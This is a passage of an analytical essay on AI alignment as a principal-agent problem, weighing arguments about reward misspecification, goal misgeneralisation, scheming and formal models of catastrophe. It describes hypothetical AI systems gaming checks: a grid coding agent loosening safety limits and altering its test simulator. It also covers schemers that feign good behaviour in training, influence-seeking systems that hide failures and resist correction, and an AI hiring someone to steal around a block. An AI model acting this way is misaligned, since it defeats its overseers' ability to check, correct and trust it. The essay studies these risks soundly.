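Developers can read every number inside a model, whereas employers cannot inspect an employee's thoughts. But as Rauba and colleagues point out, it is difficult to work out what those numbers compute, and a model's explanation of its decision may be a story constructed afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to impose one's choice, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. A developer has nearly unlimited formal authority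 over a model, but her real authority depends on how well she understands it.

An employer who discovers that a contract rewards the wrong thing may have to pay the employee to change it, whereas a developer can, at least for now, retrain the model. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that people might have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI by designing its original rewards so that it doesn't lose by accepting new ones. A more ordinary limitation is that retraining corrects only the faults somebody has noticed.

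All this removes the usual reasons employees let their employers down, such as laziness and greed. But it doesn't explain how a system without prior interests could come to pursue something other than its stated goal.

### How the gaps arise in training

The specification gap is the easier one to trace. Suppose a developer wants a language model to give useful answers. She has no formula for usefulness, so she pays people to read pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. In the standard version, which Stanczak and colleagues set out,

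chance that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(r) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being preferred. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Suppose the raters are in a hurry, and when two answers are equally useful they pick the longer one 73 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to add about one point for the extra length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. Stanczak and colleagues give such padding as a typical example of reward hacking. The training worked, but the scores left out the value of the reader's time.

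The motivation gap can arise even when the reward is for exactly what the designers want. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and rewarded it for reaching the cheese. During training, they always put the cheese somewhere in the top right of the maze, so the rules "get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top right corner.

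Nothing in the rewards distinguished these rules, so which one the network learned depended on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Kokotajlo says predicting this bias is more an art than a science, if even that.

The mazes could also be considered part of the specification, in which case the researchers specified them badly. Maier and colleagues allow for this reading when they say that limited data can count as a second source of misspecification. The distinction between the reward function and the training data still matters in practice, because the researchers needed different mazes and a better reward function would not have helped.

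### Whether inexact means dangerous

Maier and colleagues identify three training errors. None can be negative, so they never cancel out, and avoiding all three would require an unlimited model, unlimited data and unlimited computing time. Some inexactness is therefore practically certain, but the argument does not establish its size or form.

Estimation error, which comes from limited data, is the most worrying of the three because it changes the target of training, while the other two only limit how close training gets to that target. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken in natural settings. It associated insects with leaves and could fail when an insect appeared against an unusual background. This kind of fault is systematic, so it will recur whenever the same circumstances do.

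Maier and colleagues add two conditions to get from error to danger: strong optimisation and the instrumental convergence described earlier. Strong optimisation matters because it can select models for errors in their scores rather than for their quality. Suppose a developer draws candidate models at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Each has a true quality between 0 and 10, and its score equals its quality, except that one model in a thousand has a flaw that inflates its score by between 100 and 1,000 points. If she draws ten models, probably none will be flawed, and the winner's quality will average about 9. If she draws 10,000, about ten will be flawed. The one with the most inflated score will win, and its quality will average only about 5. If the flaw also caused harm, the result would be worse.

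The harm in this example comes from errors that can be far larger than any real difference in quality. If the flaw had added at most a tenth of a point, searching harder would have kept helping. In the mathematical results that Maier and colleagues rely on, the outcome also depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. They think the bad case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because its errors can grow in many directions that the proxy doesn't constrain. They also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they call for a limit on it.

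This last step is weaker than the rest. Researchers have proved the results only for particular families of probability distributions, and nobody has measured which case a real system falls into. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the point is near. The simple picture also leaves out that developers revise their measures as they find faults.

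A system's motives can also differ from its developer's in most respects without making it dangerous. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety will depend mainly on AI systems rejecting options for "rogue behavior", and much less on whether they want the same long-term outcomes as people. An accountant may care nothing for her client's business and still refuse to forge an invoice. If developers can reliably train such refusals, they can tolerate a good deal of error in the system's other motives.

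### Knowing the norms and following them

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing in 2018, a typical learning system had only the information supplied by its reward function and training environment. The box robot therefore had no information that people would mind a broken vase. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of breakages, apologies and lawsuits. If someone asks it to plan a route for the boxes, it will normally plan one that avoids the vase without being told to.

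This is a serious objection to premise 2. Most differences between employees and AI systems only weaken the analogy, but this one affects how incomplete specifications lead to harm. If people can rely on incomplete contracts because sensible agents fill in what the contracts leave out, and language models do the same, the specification gap may do little harm even though nobody has learned to write better specifications.

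Stanczak, Hadfield and colleagues accept that language models absorb many signals about norms from text, but think they still handle local and contextual rules badly. Their example is a model that suggests an evening at a bar in a place where alcohol is forbidden. The model makes this mistake because it lacks knowledge, so more capable models should make it less often. Kokotajlo assumes that an AI able to replace a research engineer would misunderstand its instructions only about as often as a smart person would.

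It is less clear whether such a system would give the norms any weight. The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets did so even though they knew what the city wanted. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* predicts that AI will easily work out what people want, but will care about things that coincide with it in training and not later. The essay compares this to human evolution, since people understood reproduction and still invented birth control because of what motivates them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises a different argument for alien AI preferences because that argument relies on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence.

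The analogy is imperfect in a way that favours the optimists. People had their desires long before anyone knew about genetic fitness, whereas a language model learns what the norms are from the same text that shows people following them, so its knowledge and habits are more likely to develop together. But the text also shows people breaking norms and includes many stories about treacherous machines. Kokotajlo takes seriously the possibility that a model could absorb its goals from such stories. Which habits prevail depends on later training, and on whether that training can distinguish a model that follows a norm from one that only appears to.

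### Whether training finds the wrong goal

Barnett and Gillen argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe* that it can't. They are writing about a future AI that could do years' worth of original scientific work, and they say the systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable. They give several examples of unintended goals that could fit the same training as the intended one.

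Suppose an AI learns to solve puzzles, and its trainers penalise it whenever it tampers with the program that checks its solutions. It may come to avoid tampering even when it expects tampering to work. But training could equally well leave it with the false belief that tampering doesn't work. An AI with that belief would behave the same way until it discovered its mistake, and would then start to tamper.

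Another of their examples bears on the refusals an AI would need to be safe. Trainers want an AI to make money legally and ethically, and they penalise it for stealing from bank accounts. It might learn the goal they intended, or it might learn to make money, along with a separate mechanism that blocks actions resembling theft. In the second case, it could later get round the block by hiring someone else to steal. An AI that manages a factory might come to value influence over the staff for its own sake, because influence always helped it run the factory.

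Barnett and Gillen stress that any one of these failures would be enough. But a long list of possible failures is alarming only if some of them are reasonably likely. To argue that some are, Barnett and Gillen rely on the claim that the intended goal is a small part of the space of goals that training allows. AI safety researchers call this a counting argument. In the general form given in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are much more likely to get an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

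Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. Their target is the argument that AI will scheme, meaning that it will behave well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. They describe a network that learned addition from 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give wrong answers to the other problems. A counting argument would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but it learned to solve problems it had never seen.

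The bad solutions are also within reach. Belrose and Pope cite researchers who deliberately trained networks to classify the training data perfectly but do no better than guessing on new data. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. So training is much more likely to find some solutions than others, and it is a mistake to count them as if each were equally likely.

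The number of bad goals does not in itself seem to be evidence that training will find one, but a counting argument can still work if it weights each goal by how readily training would find it. One reader who replied to Belrose and Pope pointed out that networks learn addition because it is simpler than a random table of answers, and that no similar reason favours the goals people want. The reader added that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would see the advantage of performing well in training. If so, its good performance would not be evidence of what its goal was. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such an AI, known as a schemer, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They base this on general tendencies of neural networks. For example, small changes in the input usually lead to small changes in the output, whereas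 a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a subtle cue.

An AI can have a motivation gap without scheming, though, as the network in the maze did. Another reader of the same essay mentioned a similar experiment with a video game, in which the AI learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. This is encouraging, because many strange rules would also have fitted the new levels, but the AI learned the intended one.

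But somebody had to think of moving the coin, and each of Barnett and Gillen's examples depends on a circumstance that never came up in training, such as the chance to hire a thief. A developer who foresees the circumstance can train for it, and Belrose and Pope's evidence suggests that the training will usually work. The motivation gap then persists because developers, like the parties to Hart's contracts, can't foresee everything. This supports premise 2 better than the analogy with self-interested employees does, but it shows only that gaps will remain in unfamiliar situations, not that they will be common or severe.

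Forecasts of which goals an AI would have vary widely. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated how likely various goals were to feature prominently in an imagined AI that can automate research engineering. They gave 25, 5 and 40 percent for the goals in the developers' written specification, and 50, 80 and 50 percent for proxies or generally useful aims such as acquiring resources. The estimates can add up to more than 100 percent because several kinds of goal may be prominent at once.

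### What the word "goal" commits one to

Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that an AI has a true inner goal that training can get right or wrong. On their view, an AI learns a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and "goal" is a convenient way to describe the pattern. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is after flies or after small black dots, which in its pond are usually flies. They answer that if the frog behaves correctly in the situations it is likely to meet, it is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters.

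That answer works as long as the frog stays in its pond. If someone rolls lead pellets past it, one description predicts that it will snap and the other that it won't. Belrose and Pope say in a footnote that a change of goal must change behaviour in some possible situation. They also list as an open question which patterns of behaviour will dominate in situations unlike the training data. So premise 2 doesn't depend on inner goals. It can be restated as the claim that training a system in some situations doesn't fully determine its behaviour in others.

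The argument for danger requires a system that pursues some outcome steadily and competently when circumstances change, because it would have to do so to gather resources or resist correction. A system that merely behaves oddly in new situations will mostly just fail. Belrose and Pope give an example of a system that would not pursue an outcome in this way. A hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations, and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the system considered vastly more plans, they would expect it to choose absurd ones that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. They would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, even though its goal could be described as avoiding lawsuits.

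Barnett and Gillen would say that such a system is no use for difficult research. A years-long scientific project runs into obstacles nobody predicted, so an AI that can finish one has to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. This is a good reason to expect more goal-directed behaviour as developers build AI for longer and harder work, but a weaker reason to expect one fixed goal that governs everything the system does.

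Kokotajlo suggests several alternatives. An AI might follow principles, such as honesty, whatever the consequences. It might pursue one goal in some contexts and another elsewhere, like a company that maximises profit until a disaster strikes nearby and then drops everything to help. It might also have consistent goals only in situations resembling its training, and act unpredictably but very competently outside them. A developer who tested such a system in familiar situations would find it faithful, but would learn little about how it would act in unfamiliar ones.

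## When an incomplete goal leads to serious harm

Most incomplete goals do modest damage. For example, a language model pads its answers, or an engineer resets a lift that needed a day's repair. The argument that AI is dangerous by default depends on much larger losses, and several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when an incomplete goal would cause them.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later described four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises and *Embedded Agency* (2019) partly illustrates:

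- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so a team that drafts basketball players on height alone misses some better players.
- In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, where strong optimisation ends up.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together without the first causing the second, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal.
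- In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the proxy, as the Chicago teachers did.

Regressional Goodhart is mostly a minor problem. A team that picks players by height still gets better players than it would by picking at random, and *Embedded Agency* treats this kind as the easiest to correct, since one can discount a high score for luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. There was little early evidence about adversarial Goodhart in AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of training against learned rewards, warned that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy and that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

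El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a simpler distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which raising the measure further is useless, and a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal, much as a few wildly inflated scores spoiled the search for a good model in the earlier example.

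### Measuring the damage

Agency loss is a poor measure of danger because it compares an agent with a perfectly faithful one. A principal who hoped for 100 and got 80 has lost 20, but she is better off than if she had hired nobody. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent, and anything below it counts as harm. A robot that knocks over a vase also causes harm by this definition, so they distinguish catastrophes from accidents using orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Orthogonal value is usually very low, because people have long arranged the world to suit their needs.

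An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. Suppose life in a town as it stands has a baseline value of 100, and an arbitrary arrangement of the same matter has an orthogonal value of 0. An agent that lowers the town's value to 99 does some harm, but one that lowers it to 5 destroys nearly everything of value there.

Marklund and colleagues deliberately avoid measuring against the worst possible outcome. People who clear a rainforest do terrible harm to its animals without meaning to, but someone trying to torment the animals would do more. The usual worry about AI is that it will cause unintended harm, like the people clearing the rainforest.

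### When the reward leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete reward eventually leaves people worse off than at the start. In their model, people care about L features of the world but can put only J of them, fewer than L, in the reward. Resources are finite, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. A robot raises the rewarded features as far as it can. If it settles at a final state, every feature missing from the reward has fallen to its minimum.

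An incomplete goal may do little harm, depending on how badly people need what it leaves out. Suppose people care about two goods, x and y, which share 10 units of resources, and a robot's reward counts only x. They start with 5 units of each. If their utility is ln x + ln y, it falls from 3.22 to −4.6 by the time the robot reaches 9.999 of x and 0.001 of y. It would keep falling without limit, because each further halving of y lowers it by another 0.69 and frees almost nothing for x. If their utility is instead √x + √y, the same robot with the same reward and resources lowers it only from 4.47 to 3.16, even when y is gone completely.

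Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss is unbounded under two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact.) The second is that some feature missing from the reward can fall low enough. However low a level of human utility we pick, the robot will end up at or below it if that feature's minimum is low enough, no matter how the robot pursues its reward. The square-root case doesn't meet the second condition, because y cannot fall below zero and having none of it is bearable.

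Leaving something out of an agent's goal is dangerous if people cannot do without it and the agent is able to use it up. For example, an agent rewarded for running trains on time may kill passengers if the reward leaves out braking distance, whereas leaving out legroom will only make them cramped.

The paper's worked example is milder. The designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward the system only for the first two. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and no score can go below zero. Suppose the system starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As it raises the two rewarded scores together, the total first climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5, so designers who checked early would conclude that their reward was working. The total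 then drops to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

The model considers only rewards that omit something entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth has criticised the model for this, because a reward could instead reflect everything people care about in a simplified way. Whether that helps depends on how the reward is simplified. In the logarithmic example, a reward of 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y badly undervalues y, yet the robot stops at 9 of x and 1 of y, where people's utility is 2.20. That is a real loss but not a disaster. A reward of x + 0.1y also counts both goods, but the robot will give up all of y to get more x, because this reward gives the last unit of y no more weight than the first.

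One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to stop the robot from changing anything the reward doesn't mention. Any increase in a suitably chosen reward would then make people better off. But designers would have to protect a long list of things they couldn't write down in the first place.

Alternatively, people could revise the reward as they go. If they start with 2 of x and 8 of y, they need x more than y, so they reward x. Their utility rises from 2.77 to 3.22 by the time the robot reaches 5 of each, and they stop it there. The proof that this works in general assumes that the robot never destroys one thing without getting more of another, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might be wasteful, people can't guarantee a better result than switching it off at once and gaining nothing. The robot must also let people revise the reward,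 and people who worry about losing control of AI doubt that it would.

### More qualities than anyone can check

A reward can also omit things because there are too many to check. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to this problem. Their first four axioms are that a piece of work has several qualities, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has finite resources. The fifth is that combining tools creates new qualities to get right, such as whether a search tool's output suits the program that receives it.

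They then assume that the agent behaves as if it gave each quality a weight:

covered quality: λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

uncovered quality: (1 − λ) × true weight

Here λ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of what the principal wants. The main result is that the agent puts less effort than the principal would choose into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover, at least when both would put some effort into every quality.

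The agent divides its effort so that a little more would be worth the same on every quality, by its own weights. Its weight on each uncovered quality is 1 − λ times that quality's true importance, and its weight on each covered quality is a larger multiple. Suppose one uncovered quality received as much effort as the principal would choose. Then every other uncovered quality would too, and every covered one would receive more than she would choose. The total would exceed the effort available, so every uncovered quality must receive less than she would choose. Only one division of effort is best for her, so this one leaves her worse off.

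Wang and Huang's result is sound and useful to developers. A developer can often inspect a reward model to see how heavily it weights each quality. If the people who rate answers struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, the reward will overweight pleasing the user. The developer can then use the result to predict, before release, that the model will flatter people.

But Wang and Huang don't establish their further claim that the problem grows "without bound" as agents acquire more tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools and their 45 pairs add 55 qualities, while a hundred tools and their 4,950 pairs add 5,050. Developers who can check five qualities per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Coverage does tend towards zero under these assumptions. Wang and Huang infer that distortion must keep growing, citing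 their main result, but that result shows only that some distortion exists. In their own model, the loss can shrink as coverage falls.

Suppose all qualities matter equally, the reward weights on the covered ones are correct, quality grows with the square root of effort, and λ is 0.9. A covered quality then has a weight of 1 and an uncovered one a weight of 0.1. With square roots, effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so a covered quality gets a hundred times as much. If c is the share of qualities covered, the principal receives this fraction of the value she could have had:

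(c + 0.1(1 − c)) ÷ √(c + 0.01(1 − c))

| Share of qualities covered | Share of effort they receive | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 99% | 23% |
| one tenth | 92% | 42% |
| one hundredth | 50% | 23% |
| one thousandth | 9% | 4% |

The loss comes from treating equally important qualities unequally. If the goal covers a tenth of them, the agent puts nearly all its effort into that tenth. If it covers only a thousandth, the agent puts about 9 percent of its effort into those qualities, even when each gets a hundred times as much as each uncovered one. The agent spreads the other 91 percent evenly over everything else, which is almost exactly what the principal wants.

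The claim holds under different assumptions. If developers divide the same total reward among fewer qualities, so that each counts for more, the loss reaches about 96 percent when they reward only a thousandth of the qualities. The loss also keeps growing if λ is 1, meaning that the agent cares only about its score. So narrow evaluation is most damaging when rewards are strong and the agent has absorbed little of what its principal wants.

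Wang and Huang also reject having a judge give the finished work a single overall score, arguing that one number covers only one dimension, however many qualities the judge considered. This seems wrong. The principal's own goal in their model is one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent rewarded with that number would not distort its work at all. A single score can work if it reflects every quality in roughly the right proportion, and a careful reader of the whole work may achieve this better than a long list of separate checks.

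The model also cannot represent catastrophe, because quality never goes below zero. At worst, the agent produces nothing of value, which is no worse than not having it. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent would start making its work harder to evaluate, and that its principal might then get less from it than from a weaker agent. They say they have not proved this.

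### Whether value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has argued that human value is fragile, so a future optimised for something slightly different would be worth almost nothing. For example, a powerful AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single ideal experience, repeated for ever. Katja Grace has replied that such examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different", as Joe Carlsmith notes in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Removing a value is a bigger change than getting its weight a little wrong.

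Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a general argument is extremal Goodhart. Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones in familiar situations. A powerful optimiser searches far beyond those situations, and if the agreement breaks down there, the outcome it ranks highest will be no better for people than an arbitrary one. Carlsmith does not consider this argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

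He also points out that the argument, as stated, applies just as well to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but taken to the extreme, classical utilitarianism favors a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarianism favors an empty one. Carlsmith still believes that a great many people, given such power, would create a far better future than the worthless ones Yudkowsky describes. If he is right, the future can be good despite some differences in values, and anyone who warns that value is fragile should specify which differences would make the future worthless.

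How much harm an incomplete goal can do depends partly on whether its error is small for every course of action or only for most, a distinction drawn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026). Suppose the stated and intended values of every possible course of action differ by at most 1 point. Then the principal loses at most 2 points when the agent optimises the stated value, because the option the agent chooses may be overrated by 1 and the option that is best for her may be underrated by 1. Stronger optimisation cannot raise this limit. If the error is small only in the cases somebody tested, the loss has no such limit, because optimisation may lead to a case where the error is huge.

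Cross and colleagues show that knowing errors are rare gives little assurance of safety. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which allow four settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. An agent might agree with the first three ratings but rate the crash 1.0. It would then choose the crash every time, because it rates that setting highest, despite being right about the other three. With twenty switches, an agent could be right about all but one of roughly a million settings and still choose the crash.

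They prove that if people consider no state of the world perfect, some catastrophic agent will pass any test that tolerates even one such error. The outlook is better if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about all of those too. If it rated any of them correctly, it would have no reason to prefer the crash.

These theorems establish that a catastrophic agent could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Counting arguments also had difficulty establishing that likelihood. The theorems also assume that the agent pursues the state it most prefers. Researchers have proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. If it had a million settings to choose from, and one of those in the best tenth caused a crash, it would choose that setting about once in 100,000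 tries.

### Rewarding outcomes and nothing else

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further. It argues that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed goal that concerns only outcomes, which it calls a consequentialist goal, leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. For example, a company might reward a system for curing cancer without specifying how. This is attractive because nobody needs to know the method in advance, but it also lets the system use any method.

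Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what people want. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but harmless, and they call its results *contemporary value*. The second understands the world extremely well but optimises an arbitrary reward, so it might rearrange everything in reach. Its results, which they call *primordial value*, are usually far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below some threshold set between the two.

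Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for fewer outages and for code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. There are fewer outages, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An engineer who noticed could easily add a rule against changing the simulator, but Marklund and colleagues say there are too many such failures to list in advance.

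Their main theorem gives the least amount of information about people's preferences that a reward must contain to keep the agent above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the worlds the designer considers possible, and taken for the most attainable outcome. D depends on how demanding the threshold is compared with an arbitrary result:

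D = v log₂(v ÷ u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) ÷ (1 − u))

where v is the threshold and u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what people want.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the multiplication comes from. There are a billion possible worlds, each with its own set of outcomes that the agent could bring about. The designer has to write the reward before anybody knows which world is real, and the agent will then choose whichever available outcome the reward ranks highest. The reward therefore needs to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every world, and information about the outcomes in one world doesn't help with the next.

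The full proof begins by replacing the reward with the best estimate of people's true preferences that can be derived from it. This estimate contains no more information than the reward and never does worse. No outcome has an average chance above p of occurring, so the agent's expected result cannot beat the average of the 1/p outcomes that the estimate ranks highest. For the agent to clear the threshold, those outcomes must therefore be much better than arbitrary ones. Showing that they are takes at least D bits of information per outcome on average, and these amounts can be added together because the theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others.

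The proof works, but how much it matters in practice depends on how large the two factors are. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that a reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, and the length of a description tells us little about that. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick one out, even if writing it down would take terabytes. With the numbers above, the requirement comes to half a gigabyte, which is large, but it would be astronomical only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

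The independence assumption is also very strong. If we know that one blackout is bad, we can normally infer that a similar one is too. Marklund and colleagues address this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members are equally good, so that the reward needs to cover only the groups. They argue that the number of groups would still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is unreachable, the others probably are too.

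This is doubtful. Nobody can ensure that the grid's logs for next Tuesday will exactly match a particular text, but in almost any world an operator can keep the lights on and change nothing important. If a broad group of outcomes like that is nearly always attainable, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only about 4 bits, which rules out almost nothing. Perhaps no designer could describe the group in a way that a very capable agent couldn't exploit. An agent that rewrites the simulator might also fake an ordinary-looking log. But the theorem doesn't show this, so it would need a separate argument.

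The result also assumes that optimising an arbitrary reward leaves people with almost nothing. If u is 0.4 instead of 0.001, D falls from 4 bits to 0.03. A very low u is reasonable for an agent that can rearrange the whole world, but less so for one that can change only a single company's code, when engineers can restore the old version and software cannot override the physical limits of the equipment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states that any argument for catastrophe must explain why the relevant safeguards would fail. In the grid example, the agent gets past the simulated tests, but the example gives no reason why every other safeguard would fail too.

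### Limiting how hard the agent tries

The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment completely and finds the exact optimum. No real system does this, but the proof seems to require only that the agent choose among attainable outcomes using the reward alone. Weaker agents are less dangerous to people because they stay close to ordinary ways of acting, and the world is already arranged so that ordinary actions mostly turn out all right. People lose that protection when an agent considers only outcomes.

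This is why limiting capability helps. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent penalized for straying from a set of default policies will do better than those defaults if it has a suitable reward and optimizes it weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their proof uses a reward that is mostly random noise, with a small component that reflects what people want. When the agent optimizes this reward weakly, the noise cancels out on average but the small component does not, so people gain. Weak optimization has a similar effect in the two-goods example. If the robot starts with 2 of x and 8 of y and stops near 5 of each, people are better off, even though the reward doesn't include y.

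Developers often apply similar restraint already, by penalising a language model in training for moving too far from its pretrained version or by stopping the training early. Goldilocks' law lends this practice some support, but it shows only that a helpful combination of reward and restraint exists, not how much restraint is enough. The proof also assumes that the reward's errors are unrelated to what people want, which isn't true of a reward that consistently favours flattery. Restraint also makes an agent less likely to find a new cure for cancer, because it keeps the agent close to familiar methods.

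Finally, the theorem concerns a reward fixed before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues expect a designer who keeps correcting the reward to need much less information at the outset. If she can correct it every week, she has to get only the coming week right, as long as the agent cannot do irreversible damage in that time and does not stop her from making the next correction. They also say that their results apply to any objective the AI industry's current methods produce, but they leave open whether a system that no longer learns after release, as is true of most deployed systems, behaves as though it were optimising a goal at all.

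## Whether a more capable agent is worse for its principal

Economists have studied highly rational agents for decades and have mostly found losses that a principal can tolerate. If the same is true of AI, premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because greater capability need not make a given gap much more harmful. The argument would then depend mostly on premise 4, that the restraints on human agents don't carry over to AI. A dispute that began in 2019 tested both premises.

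### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a two-part account of an AI catastrophe that doesn't involve a single malicious machine taking its makers by surprise.

The first part is about goals that people can measure. A political campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result would show that it had succeeded. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference by searching through far more strategies than people could. A police force told to reduce complaints might hide its failures and intimidate citizens.

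For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, so they also hand that job to AI systems, which pursue some measurable goal of their own. People do get richer for a time, and sensible observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. By the end, human intentions have little influence on where society is going.

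The first part of the story describes a specification gap on the scale of a whole society, and the second describes a motivation gap. Training tries out a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would score well once it understood its situation, because doing the job well is a good way to be given more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such policies. He finds it very plausible that it would by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. One reason he gives for hope is that training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence.

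Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless while people could still do without them. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off failures that spread from one automated system to the next, until people could no longer recover. The systems would then gain more by securing influence over what came afterwards than by continuing to behave well.

### Hanson's objection

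Hanson took this to be a claim about agency. On his reading, Christiano fears that more capable AI systems will extract so much rent, and cause their principals such losses, that people end up far worse off than before. Hanson knew of nothing in academic work on agency to support this. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other. But they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational agent, which Hanson equates with an infinitely smart one, and the rents and losses are still modest.

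He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He says it is far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing a cleverer adviser, or when all the available advisers become cleverer, and he suspects the child does better.

The assumption of perfect rationality shows less than Hanson suggests. In a typical model, the agent chooses whether to work or shirk, or how to divide his hours. Once he can tell which option is best for him, extra intelligence makes no difference, because he can't think of an option the economist left out. Armstrong pointed out in a discussion of his reply to Hanson that if every agent in a model is unboundedly rational, the model can't show what happens when agents get smarter. He added that the lack of a finding could mean that nobody has looked.

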